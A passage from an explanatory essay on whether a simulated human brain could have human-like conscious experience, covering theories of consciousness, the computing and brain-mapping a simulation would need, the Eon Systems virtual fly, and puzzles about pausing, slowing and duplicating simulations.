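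Another prediction conflicts with Maudlin's supervenience claim that experience depends only on the physical activity taking place at the time. Marshall and colleagues say that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, but not if something prevents them from firing. Disabling an idle part of your brain could therefore change your experience without changing activity elsewhere. This would be hard to test directly, since your reports would stay the same.

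The best-known test of the theory was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on their predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes inside the skull.

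Supporters of integrated information theory expected areas at the back of the cortex to represent an image, and to stay synchronised, for as long as the person saw it. Activity there did track how long the image lasted, but the sustained synchronisation didn't appear. Workspace theorists expected the front of the brain to represent what people saw, with a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Frontal areas carried some details of the images but not others, and the burst when an image vanished was mostly missing.

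Neither theory did well enough to win. The predictions were also about where and when activity occurs in human brains, so even a clear win for integrated information theory wouldn't have shown that a computer lacks the causal structure that consciousness needs.

### Global workspace theory and other rivals

*AI and Consciousness* describes global workspace theory as probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. On this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, and a few pieces of information at a time gain access to a shared workspace, which makes them available to memory, planning and speech. It seems possible to build these features into conventional computers, according to the article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In 2017 the theory's leading advocate, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, argued with two collaborators that a few straightforward changes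 could make self-driving cars conscious.

If that is enough for a car, an accurate simulation of a whole brain should qualify easily. Information about the simulated basketball game would reach the simulated systems for memory and speech just as it does in a living fan, so the simulated fan would see the game. It wouldn't matter that the computer ran everything on one shared processor. A workspace theorist could still hold that the broadcast produces experience only in living neurons, but would need a separate argument, perhaps one like Seth's.

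Higher-order theorists think a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state, and a good enough simulation would include whatever processes do this. According to *Consciousness in the Brain*, recurrent processing theorists think feedback within the sensory areas may be enough for experience, even if the person can't report it. A simulated brain would include this feedback too, since the values for each visual area would affect the others and be affected by them. But these theorists could mean either that the computation must contain loops or that the hardware must. If only the computation matters, the simulated fan could see the game. If the hardware needs separate parts that act directly on one another, an ordinary computer might fail for much the same reason as Findlay and colleagues' computer.

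## How much of a brain must be simulated, and how far has anyone got?

Someone who thinks that a simulated brain would be conscious has to say how much of the brain the simulation must include. It almost certainly has to include the neurons and doesn't have to copy the colour of the blood vessels. There are many levels of detail in between, and the choice affects how hard the simulation is to build and which theories would count it as conscious.

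Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulating a brain from matching its outputs. They imagine training a language model on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing, because it would reproduce the causes of the writing, though only at some chosen level of detail.

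### Levels of detail

The coarsest models treat a whole region of the brain, or a large population of similar neurons, as one unit with an average level of activity. In such a model, activity in the visual areas might rise when a picture appears, but no part of the model corresponds to a single neuron.

Other models represent every neuron separately, as a point with no shape. The most common kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V follows a simple rule:

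τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

Here, I is the input from other neurons, V_rest is the voltage at rest, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back towards rest. Whenever V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and V resets. The voltage of every neuron it connects to then rises slightly if the connection is excitatory and falls slightly if it is inhibitory.

Real neurons have long branches, and signals can interact on a branch before they reach the cell body. Modellers can capture some of this by dividing each neuron into compartments with their own voltages, and by adding equations for the channels that let charged atoms through the membrane. They can also include the effects of chemicals such as dopamine, which change how whole groups of neurons respond. In principle, they could even simulate individual molecules.

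Modelling single neurons is probably detailed enough for Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, but point neurons may still be too simple. If dopamine changes how a neuron responds, and so what the person does, the model needs something that plays dopamine's role. A workspace theorist might accept a coarser model, since even a model of whole brain regions could broadcast information widely. But it is hard to see how such a model could have an experience as specific as seeing a red uniform next to a yellow one, and a Type-1 simulation needs experiences like that.

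How much of a brain to simulate matters mainly to people who already accept that running some program would be enough for consciousness. Seth thinks consciousness needs real metabolism, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it needs real electrical oscillations. Even a simulation of every molecule in the brain would only represent these processes. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how the computer itself is wired, so the level of detail in a simulation on an ordinary machine makes little difference to them.

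### How much computing power does a brain need?

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons. If each one connects to 10^4 others and fires ten times a second, the number of signals that arrive at connections every second is:

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16

A computer that used one operation for each signal would therefore need 10^16 operations a second to keep up with a living brain. All three inputs are rough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that energy budgets for rodent cortex use a rate of about four signals a second, and the largest wiring map of mouse cortex gives roughly 4,400 connections per neuron. With those two figures, the total falls to about 2 × 10^15.

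In *Natural evil*, Dainton gives a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for the brain. The bottom of the range matches an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Dainton cited in 2002. Moravec put the power of a single retina at about a billion instructions a second and took the whole brain to be a hundred thousand times bigger.

Researchers can also estimate the computation needed by scaling up from the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 0.3 million operations a second if modellers treat it as a point, and about 4 million if they divide it into five compartments. For a mouse with some 70 million neurons, they put the total at around 10^14 operations a second, which matches Moravec's estimate for an entire human brain. The scaled-up figures in the table are probably too low, because they assume that a human neuron needs no more computation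 than a mouse neuron.

| Estimate or machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, scaled up from the retina (Moravec) | 10^14 |
| Human brain, one operation per signal | 10^16 |
| Human brain, Dainton's range | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Human brain, scaled up from mouse point neurons | 3 × 10^16 |
| Human brain, scaled up from mouse neurons with five compartments | 4 × 10^17 |
| El Capitan, standard test | 1.8 × 10^18 |
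| LineShine, standard test | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| LineShine, test that depends more on moving data | 2.2 × 10^16 |

El Capitan, in California, was the fastest machine in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), a ranking of the world's supercomputers. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has since overtaken it and, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), draws 42 megawatts. Both machines' scores on the standard test exceed every estimate for the brain in the table.

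That test overstates how fast these machines would simulate a brain, though, because its calculations let processors stay busy with data they already have. In a brain simulation, a neuron that fires has to affect thousands of others, whose values may be stored in distant parts of the machine. A second test, which makes processors wait for data much more often, is probably a better guide. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine scored 22 petaflops on it, or 1% of its speed on the first test. This is only about twice the simplest estimate for a human brain.

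Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between processors now limit large simulations more than raw speed does. They allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 1.5 to 3 million gigabytes. One of the best current chips holds 288 gigabytes, so just storing the model would take about 5,000 to 10,000 of them. That many chips is within reach. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the two largest AI data centres together have the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

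### How did Dainton's forecasts turn out?

In 2002 Dainton reported a forecast that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and desktop machines by 2030. Bostrom's more cautious forecast, which Dainton also reported, was that supercomputers would do so by around 2025.

Bostrom's forecast has come true on speed, since El Capitan was 18 times faster in 2025 than the top of Dainton's later range. The 2010 forecast is harder to judge, because the fastest machine that year performed about 2.6 × 10^15 operations a second, which is well above Moravec's estimate for the brain but below 10^16. The 2030 forecast for desktops is also hard to judge. A single top-end chip can already exceed Moravec's figure, but such chips are usually found in data centres, and desktops are still far below the higher estimates.

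In his later paper, Dainton mentioned a prediction that exaflop machines, capable of 10^18 operations a second, would arrive in 2018. The first in the TOP500 ranking, Frontier, appeared in 2022. The four-year delay does not affect his argument that computing power is not a serious obstacle to Type-1 simulations.

In 2002 Dainton wrote that a simulation would require fine-grained knowledge of the brain's structure and workings as well as hardware. He thought this knowledge might build up over a few decades, and he suggested that S-simulations could be possible within half a century or so, which would be around 2052.

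### What would chemistry add?

All these estimates assume that a brain simulation can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. Suppose it can't, and that each of the 10^15 connections needs 100 numbers to describe its chemical state, which the computer updates every tenth of a millisecond. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the cost grows:

10^15 × 100 × 10^4 = 10^21

At its headline speed, LineShine would need about seven and a half minutes to simulate one second of life, or more than twelve hours if the chemistry required updates every microsecond.

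Simulating a brain atom by atom would take far more computing power. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, and simulations of moving atoms typically advance by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at a time. Even with one operation per atom at each step, simulating one brain in real time would take 10^41 operations a second. Dainton quotes Bostrom's estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42, enough for about ten brains.

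A simulation doesn't have to run in real time. If the virtual world slowed down along with the simulated brain, the simulated subject couldn't notice. So if the simulation included a moderate amount of chemistry, a shortage of computing power would make simulated lives slow and expensive, but not impossible.

### How exact does the copy have to be?

Godfrey-Smith, who worried that artificial neurons might fire slightly late, raises the same problem for a simulated brain. He asks how precisely a "perfect" duplicate must match the original's timing, but calls the question ill-posed, because two brains can only be functionally similar to some degree and always differ in some finer detail.

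Chalmers accepts that a perfect simulation would probably have to go down to fundamental physics, but he doesn't think a perfect one is needed. He thinks the timing only has to be accurate to within the brain's own noise, as with artificial neurons.

This standard greatly reduces the computing a simulation needs. If a neuron's timing naturally varies by a tenth of a millisecond, for example, a model that updated the neuron every femtosecond would need 10^11 times as many updates as one that updated it every tenth of a millisecond, and would be no more humanlike.

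But noise only helps modellers decide how precisely to calculate what they have put in the model, not what they can leave out. Leaving out dopamine would cause a consistent error, not just add a little noise. People who lose most of the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits develop Parkinson's disease, because the loss affects their brains in the same way all the time and random variation doesn't make up for it.

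Chalmers's standard also wouldn't be enough for a copy of a particular person whose thoughts continued to match the original's. Small differences in timing would probably grow, and the two would soon be thinking about different things. A Type-1 simulation doesn't need that accuracy, because Dainton's definition requires only experience of the human kind.

### Wiring maps

To reproduce a particular brain's activity, modellers need to know which neurons connect to which. The usual method works only on dead tissue. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome.

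The best-known complete map of an adult brain is FlyWire, from a female fruit fly. It contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map took 33 person-years of correction, or about 19 minutes per neuron. Researchers on an earlier project needed more than 11 hours per neuron for the same kind of brain. Another group has since mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that serves as its spinal cord.

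Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected connections. People have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

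The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost around $7 billion and a human brain around $10 trillion. These figures are probably too low at today's prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish. A human map would need at least 2 zettabytes (2 trillion gigabytes) of storage before compression.

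Even a complete map of a brain's connections leaves out a great deal. Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape and where it touches others, but they show very little about its receptors and ion channels, which affect how strongly it responds. They also often miss gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly between cells. A map also records only one animal at one moment. In the worm *C. elegans*, as many as 40 to 50% of the connections can differ between individuals of the same age.

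### What have the fly models got right?

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model of more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, the team set the strength of each connection by counting synapses in the map, and used predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to decide whether it excited or inhibited its targets.

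That left one number to choose, the same scaling factor for every connection in the brain. The researchers adjusted it until activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made one motor neuron, which helps extend the mouthparts, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and antenna grooming. It also led to the discovery that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The model has only one adjustable number, so its accuracy suggests that the wiring explains much of how the brain produces some simple behaviours.

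Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from wiring maps and found the neuron properties the maps lacked by training the model to detect motion in scenes from an animated film. The trained model reproduced known facts about the real system, such as which cells respond to movement in which direction. It did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or the signs of the connections (whether they excite or inhibit).

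Still, feeding and grooming depend on fairly direct routes from sensation to movement, which makes them favourable cases for simulation. Shiu's model has no gap junctions, doesn't learn, and treats chemicals like dopamine as simple excitation. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet built a model of the whole fly brain in which all the neurons show even their normal resting activity.

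The lack of resting activity matters more for consciousness than for grooming. People go on having experiences in a dark, quiet room, so a human brain model that did nothing until someone switched on a sensory neuron would be a poor candidate for a stream of consciousness. It also matters for Godfrey-Smith's view of electrical oscillations, which he bases partly on research with flies, including a study that linked oscillations in the central brain to what the fly was attending to. A model without resting activity can't show whether the fly's brain would work without those oscillations.

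### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company said it had connected a complete fly brain to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal" and saying that nobody knows what its experience is, but that the company takes the possibility seriously.

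The company's technical account is much more modest. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team, which includes Shiu, describes combining his brain model with Lappalainen's visual model and an existing virtual body. The loop works in four steps:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
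2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions to steer, go forward, groom or feed.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the legs. The team had already trained these controllers to imitate the movements of real flies. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands to its body, but the software uses only a few, and the team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

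The video shows activity in the visual system, but Eon Systems calls it somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The simulation largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. The company compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to study steering, but it means much of the lifelike movement in the video comes from outside the brain model.

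Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, argues that a body like this can make almost any input look like behaviour, because its built-in gait turns even noise into steps. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint described a network based on a worm's wiring that could control a virtual fly's body, so such control doesn't show that a network reproduces a fly's brain.

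The virtual fly shows that a signal can travel from simulated dust, through a model of the fly's wiring, to the right grooming command, though Shiu's team had already shown most of that without a body. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and the virtual fly may just qualify. But it scores near the bottom of their scale for emulations on learning and chemical signalling. "Uploaded" suggests that the company moved an individual animal into a computer, with whatever it had learned and perhaps whatever it felt, but nothing in the company's technical account supports that.

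### Bigger models aren't necessarily better copies

Unlike the small fly models, the largest simulations mostly don't follow a real animal's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that teams using large clusters of graphics chips have run models approaching the size of the human brain, but with simplified neurons, and mainly to test whether the hardware could run them. No one has a human wiring map, so modellers have to generate the connections from general rules, such as how often one type of cell connects to another.

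A model with 10^11 neurons and statistically plausible connections might produce realistic rhythms, but there would be no reason to expect it to know English or remember a childhood. Chalmers requires only wiring that some human could have, not a copy of any particular person's. Matching average statistics is a long way from ensuring that.

Programmers might avoid the need for a scan by simulating a newborn's brain and letting it grow up in a virtual world. They would then have to know how experience changes connections, and how neurons grow and die, well enough to keep errors from piling up over twenty simulated years. Most current brain models include little or no learning.

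Models of mouse cortex fall between these extremes. Some include biophysically detailed neurons, but researchers still have to infer much of the wiring with algorithms. Neuron count alone is a poor way to rank these projects. Shiu's model has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain, yet we know more about whether it is right than about whether the largest simulations are, because his team could check it against living flies.

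### Which obstacle matters most?

The worm *C. elegans* is a useful test case because it has only 302 neurons, which any laptop could simulate, and researchers published its first wiring map in 1986. If computing power and wiring were enough, we would have had a faithful worm emulation decades ago. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models that reproduce some of the worm's basic movements, but say current models run for only seconds and none includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling chemicals. Researchers also lack basic electrical measurements for much of the worm's nervous system.

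So computing power isn't the main obstacle at present. Better measurement of living brains would help a great deal, since a wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can measure this by stimulating a neuron and watching the rest. The fly brain has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, but only around 0.01% of pairs are in contact. If neurons that don't touch have little direct effect on each other, that would leave about 2 million pairs to test.

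Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. In young zebrafish, which are transparent, researchers can record about 80% of neurons, but only around once a second, far too slowly to catch individual signals. The most recorded in mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recordings of mammals for the foreseeable future.

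To get around this, they suggest that researchers first study worms, flies and young fish in as much detail as possible, and learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules. The researchers could then apply these lessons to maps of dead mammalian brains, which stay still and can be mapped slowly. There is some evidence that this could work. A model of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish's brainstem correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons responded to eye position in 20 other fish.

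The plan depends on knowing which features of dead tissue to measure, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it is a central and unresolved question which biological details matter. This seems the most basic of the three obstacles. If researchers knew that receptors were essential and that most other proteins weren't, they would know what to stain for, how much data to store and how large a computer they needed.

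Experiments can answer this question for behaviour. Researchers could remove neuropeptides from a good worm model and see whether it still behaved like a worm. On a functionalist view of consciousness, a detail could probably be left out if it made no difference to what a simulated person could do, think or report. People who tie experience to the brain's chemistry wouldn't accept that test, and no emulation project is trying to provide a different one.

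Programmers who were unsure which details matter could include everything, but then computing power would become the obstacle after all. Simulating a human brain takes 10^16 operations a second if only the signals between neurons matter, and 10^41 if every atom does.

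## What would make a simulated subject's experience like ours?

Suppose that a simulation has experience. It is a Type-1 simulation only if that experience is also of the human kind. Imagine a simulated fan at a simulated basketball game, modelled on a living fan at a real one. Her experience might be exactly like the living fan's, or it might have the same structure but different qualities. For example, she might find the colour of the uniforms closer to orange than to green, as we do with red, but see a colour that no human has ever seen. Or the computer might produce only fragments of experience, such as a patch of colour or a trace of sound, without any subject who experiences the game.

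Functionalists expect the fan's experience to be the same as ours if the model includes enough detail. Chalmers does too, because of his principle of organisational invariance. Someone who accepts that silicon duplicates are conscious but rejects the dancing qualia argument can expect the fan's experience to differ in quality from ours. They might think a system's organisation determines which experiences resemble which, while its material determines what those experiences are like.

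Human colours don't form a symmetrical pattern, though, which leaves less room for this than it seems. The most vivid yellows are pale and the most vivid blues are dark, so if the fan's yellows and blues swapped places, their relations to black and white would change. To keep all the relations between her colours the same, she might need qualities unlike any of ours. Dainton would presumably not count that as experience of our kind, since he rejected functionalism for leaving out the intrinsic qualities of experience. A difference in quality would matter more for pain than for colour, because it is hard to see how something could have none of the quality of pain and still hurt.

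Integrated information theory predicts fragments of experience, at least in an ordinary computer. Other theories disagree about what an incomplete simulation would experience. If programmers simulated the visual areas correctly but the rest of the brain incorrectly, Lamme's view suggests that the simulation might include visual experiences that nobody could report. Global workspace theory implies that there would be no experience, because nothing would broadcast the visual information.

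### What holds a stream together?

A simulation could reproduce every moment of experience correctly and still not produce a stream of consciousness. Dainton thinks co-consciousness unifies experience, according to *Co-consciousness*, a review of his book *Stream of Consciousness*. Two experiences are co-conscious if you have them together, as when you feel a pain in your foot while listening to music. Shores (2013) writes in *Ch. 5 of Dainton's Stream of Consciousness* that Dainton uses the same relation to explain how a stream holds together over time.

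In music, as Hoerl (2026) points out in *Time Perception*, it matters whether you hear two notes together or one after the other. Suppose you hear the notes C, D and E in turn. You hear C give way to D and then D to E, but by the time E sounds you no longer hear C. The experience of D is co-conscious with each of the experiences on either side of it, so it links them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* distinguishes three accounts of how we experience change:

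- **Cinematic:** a stream is a rapid series of momentary experiences, like the still frames of a film.
- **Retentional:** each experience is momentary, but it also represents the recent past, so your experience of D includes a representation of C.
- **Extensional:** an experience of change itself takes time, and the change from C to D is spread across it.

Dainton defends an extensional account, in which neighbouring stretches of experience overlap by sharing parts. Philosophers call the longest change you can experience as a whole the specious present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, Dainton estimates that it lasts half a second or less, and other philosophers' estimates range from about 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel suggested two to three seconds, but you can check that this is too long by clapping three times, a second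 apart. At the third clap, you remember the first but no longer hear it.

If a brain model advances a tenth of a millisecond at a time, half a second of experience takes 5,000 steps. A single step might contain an experience of one note giving way to another on a retentional account, but could not on an extensional account.

### Pausing, slowing and scattering a simulation

Suppose the operators stop the simulation while the fan is listening to a long whistle, save its state, and restart it a week later. The simulation then enters the same state it would have entered without the pause, so she says that the whistle was unbroken. A retentional theorist can easily agree, because her first state after the pause already represents the earlier part of the whistle. On an extensional account, a single experience of the whistle would have to have parts a week apart.

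That may be acceptable, though it sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes felt duration from clock time, and writes seconds of felt duration as "seconds*". A week in which the computer does nothing might contain zero seconds*, so the fan would have no gap in her experience to notice. Dainton's account is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because it describes how the experiences in a stream are related to each other, and we would also need to know which physical processes relate them.

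We might also ask whether the same subject exists after the pause. In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton argues that we could survive drastic changes to our memories and personality as long as our stream of consciousness continued. Dreamless sleep interrupts that stream, so he proposes that a person is a set of capacities for experience, which can last through the night. A sleeper's brain is still active and a loud noise can wake the sleeper, whereas a saved file does nothing until someone loads it. If the file and an idle computer together keep the capacity for experience, the fan survives the pause. Otherwise, restarting the program might create a new subject with her memories.

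If the simulation ran a million times slower than life, half a second of experience would take almost six days, and sixteen waking hours would take more than 1,800 years. If the virtual game slowed down as well, the fan would notice no difference and would say that the game lasted the usual time.

A functionalist would say that she is right, because felt duration depends on how fast her mental processes run compared with one another and with her surroundings. Human experience gives this limited support. A minute can feel longer than 60 seconds when you are waiting for a pan to boil, and Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, raises the possibility that digital people differ dramatically from us in how much subjective time they live through. A flash of light lasting a millisecond can also produce an experience lasting 100 to 400 milliseconds. But this shows only that an experience can outlast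 its stimulus, not that felt duration is independent of how long the underlying brain process takes. Godfrey-Smith thinks that even an extra millisecond changes an experience, so he has no reason to expect a brain process slowed a million times to feel normal.

It is also hard to imagine a very slow simulation being conscious. A comment in the forum discussion *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* considers a clerk who works one out on paper. If we sped up the scene until we could talk with the simulated person, the commenter says, the clerk would be invisible and would live billions of years for every simulated nanosecond. On the simplest estimate of the brain's computing, 10^16 operations a second, a clerk doing one operation a second would need about four months to simulate a nanosecond and over 300 million years to simulate a second. As with Block's slow aliens, this difference in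 speed is a good reason to distrust our feeling that the simulated person couldn't be conscious, but it gives us no reason to think they are.

Operators could also split the simulation of the fan between two machines, with her visual areas in Tokyo and her auditory areas in Lima. If each message took a tenth of a second and the machines waited for each other at every step, a simulated second would take about 17 minutes. The same simulated events would still cause one another, so a functionalist would expect her to see the shot and hear the cheer in one experience. If the cable broke and both machines carried on, nothing in Tokyo could affect anything in Lima, and it would be hard to defend the claim that a single experience still included both the sight and the sound.

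In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated copy of a man called Paul Durham counts to ten while the computer calculates the moments of his mental life out of order and on scattered machines. He notices nothing unusual. The novel builds on this to suggest that events scattered through the universe like dust could make up a mind, whatever order they occur in.

But each state of a brain model depends on the one before, so the computer can't calculate the tenth second first unless it already has a starting state, such as one saved from an earlier run in the normal order. Suppose it divides that run into ten one-second pieces, loads the right starting state for each, and calculates them in a random order. If the tenth piece comes first, the copy says "ten" and remembers counting to nine, although the computer hasn't yet recalculated any of that counting. So if he says he noticed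 nothing, that isn't evidence that his stream of experience is intact.

Within each piece, earlier states still cause later ones, so the scrambled run is more than a replayed recording. A functionalist can accept that each piece contains a second of experience. But the end of one piece doesn't cause the start of the next, since both depend on the earlier run. On Dainton's account, the chain might break at these joins. If each piece were a single step long, almost no causal connections would remain, and the scrambled run would be little more than a recording. Egan's dust has no causal connections of the right kind, and fails Chalmers's test for running a program, as the rock did.

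### How many subjects would there be?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or only one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world.

Bostrom finds this very implausible, and argues that the problem would be worse in an infinite universe. There, every possible human brain state would probably occur somewhere whatever we did, so nobody could cause additional pain. We also couldn't learn much from measurements, since the experience of seeing a mistaken reading would occur exactly once, just like the experience of seeing a correct one. He adds that whether your brain produced a new experience tonight would depend on what had happened in distant galaxies. A supporter of Unification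 could say that the two brains produce one experience jointly, but this doesn't answer the objection about pain.

Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, Zuboff, who imagines swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. Zuboff argues that you never move across during the swap, yet end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is where, and that there could be two streams of experience throughout.

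He then assumes that a computer can be conscious, and imagines gradually turning one into two. The computer runs a mind together with its virtual world, and he does the following to every wire, memory cell and logic gate:

1. Leave the wire as it is, with signals passing along it.
2. Imagine a flat surface running down its length, dividing it into two halves, with no current crossing from one half to the other.
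3. Insert a thin sheet of insulation where the imaginary surface was.
4. Cut through the insulation and move the halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each gets the current and voltage the original had.

The process starts with one stream of experience and, if Duplication is true, ends with two. Imagining a surface can't create a mind, and moving apart two computers that already work independently shouldn't either. Bostrom concludes that the new stream appears at step 3, when each half becomes able to calculate independently. Before then, if something had blocked one half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the other half.

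This conflicts with Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on the physical activity taking place. No current crosses the surface in step 2, so the insulation changes only what would happen in other circumstances. Yet Bostrom thinks it doubles the amount of experience. Someone who agrees with Maudlin could say there were two streams from the beginning. But we could imagine dividing the wire in countless other places, and it would be absurd to count a stream for each. Bostrom's answer seems better, although it means that the number of subjects can depend on differences that don't affect the physical activity.

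Bostrom also considers a computer that is only partly duplicated. Suppose each logic gate has a twin, and the two combine their results before passing them on. He says this produces only one stream of experience, because a single gate does far too little to have an experience. If larger sections worked separately for longer, part of the stream would eventually occur twice. So a computer with a backup processor might contain one fan if the processors combined their results at every step, and two if they worked separately for an hour.

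Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as a computer's hardware becomes less reliable, so that there might be 0.85 of a mind, whose experience felt no different from that of a whole one. He considers a computer whose logic gates each give the right answer with a probability of 0.99, and a run in which every gate happens to be right. We can make the gates less and less reliable, until they choose at random and are all right by luck. The computer runs the program when its gates are reliable, but not when they are random. A sharp cutoff between the two seems arbitrary, and no part of the experience should disappear before any other.

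If that is possible, Joe's experience could fade in quantity as his neurons were replaced, and the uniforms would still look bright red to him until the end. He would never be wrong about what his experience was like. Bostrom points out that this undermines the fading qualia argument but does not refute organisational invariance.

Bostrom explains that there is less pain in 0.3 of a mind in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two. This is hard to accept, because the second person is somebody whose suffering has been added, and there is nobody comparable in the case of 0.3 of a mind. He also mentions an alternative, that there may be no definite answer to whether an unreliable computer is running the program. This fits better with Mogensen's account of borderline consciousness and doesn't require fractions of a subject.

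### What would a virtual body have to supply?

Godfrey-Smith points out that a hot shower warms the brain and a skateboard crash jolts it. This makes it seriously difficult to reproduce these experiences for someone lying on a couch with implants, because their brain stays still and at an even temperature. Chalmers replies that the problem disappears when the brain is part of the simulation, since programmers can then simulate the warming and jolting too.

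This is a good reply, but the model needs to contain something that heat can change. In the standard equations for a nerve impulse, warming a neuron by ΔT degrees Celsius makes its membrane channels open and close about 3^(ΔT/10) times as fast. A fever that warms the brain by 1°C would therefore speed them up by about 12%. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no channels, so its programmers would have to add the effects of heat separately. Otherwise, the simulated person would get signals from warm skin, but the neurons in her brain would behave as if they were still at normal temperature.

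A virtual body must also turn intended movements into changes in what the person senses, so that the court swings left when she turns her head right. It must supply signals from her muscles and balance organs that agree with what she sees, along with a heartbeat, breathing, hunger and a full bladder. And it must affect her brain through the blood; otherwise adrenaline, alcohol and a missed lunch would make no difference to her.

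If Seth is right that emotions come from predicting the body's internal signals, a simulated fan with perfect eyes but no simulated heart or gut might watch the last seconds of a close game without excitement. Dreams suggest that the brain can produce experiences like ours without some of the body's usual signals. Someone can dream of running or falling while their eyes are shut and most of their muscles are paralysed. But their heart and lungs are still sending signals, and their brain has had years of practice with a real body, so dreams don't show that a brain that never had any kind of body could have experiences like ours.

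The virtual body doesn't have to be as detailed as the simulated brain. Programmers could replace the chemistry of a simulated stomach with a few rules, as long as the brain received the right signals and nutrients at the right times. A stricter version of Godfrey-Smith's worry is that simulated heat isn't hot. That matters only if heat contributes to experience other than by changing what neurons do, and neither he nor Chalmers gives a reason to think it does.

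### Can a program write someone's thoughts?

The easiest way to control the fan's experience is to change the game, since changing her memories and beliefs is much harder. If programmers wanted her to believe that she grew up in Lisbon, she would need memories of its streets, some knowledge of Portuguese and no memory of growing up elsewhere. Memories share connections in the brain, so altering the connections behind one would probably damage others. It might be simpler to let her grow up in a virtual Lisbon, though that would take twenty simulated years.

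In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton distinguishes active from passive simulations. In an active simulation, a machine controls a subject's surroundings, but her actions come from her own beliefs, desires and character. In a passive simulation, the program settles every experience in advance, including her decisions, although it seems to her that she is choosing freely. He says that such a subject has only an apparent psychology, and that her real one is suppressed or doesn't exist.

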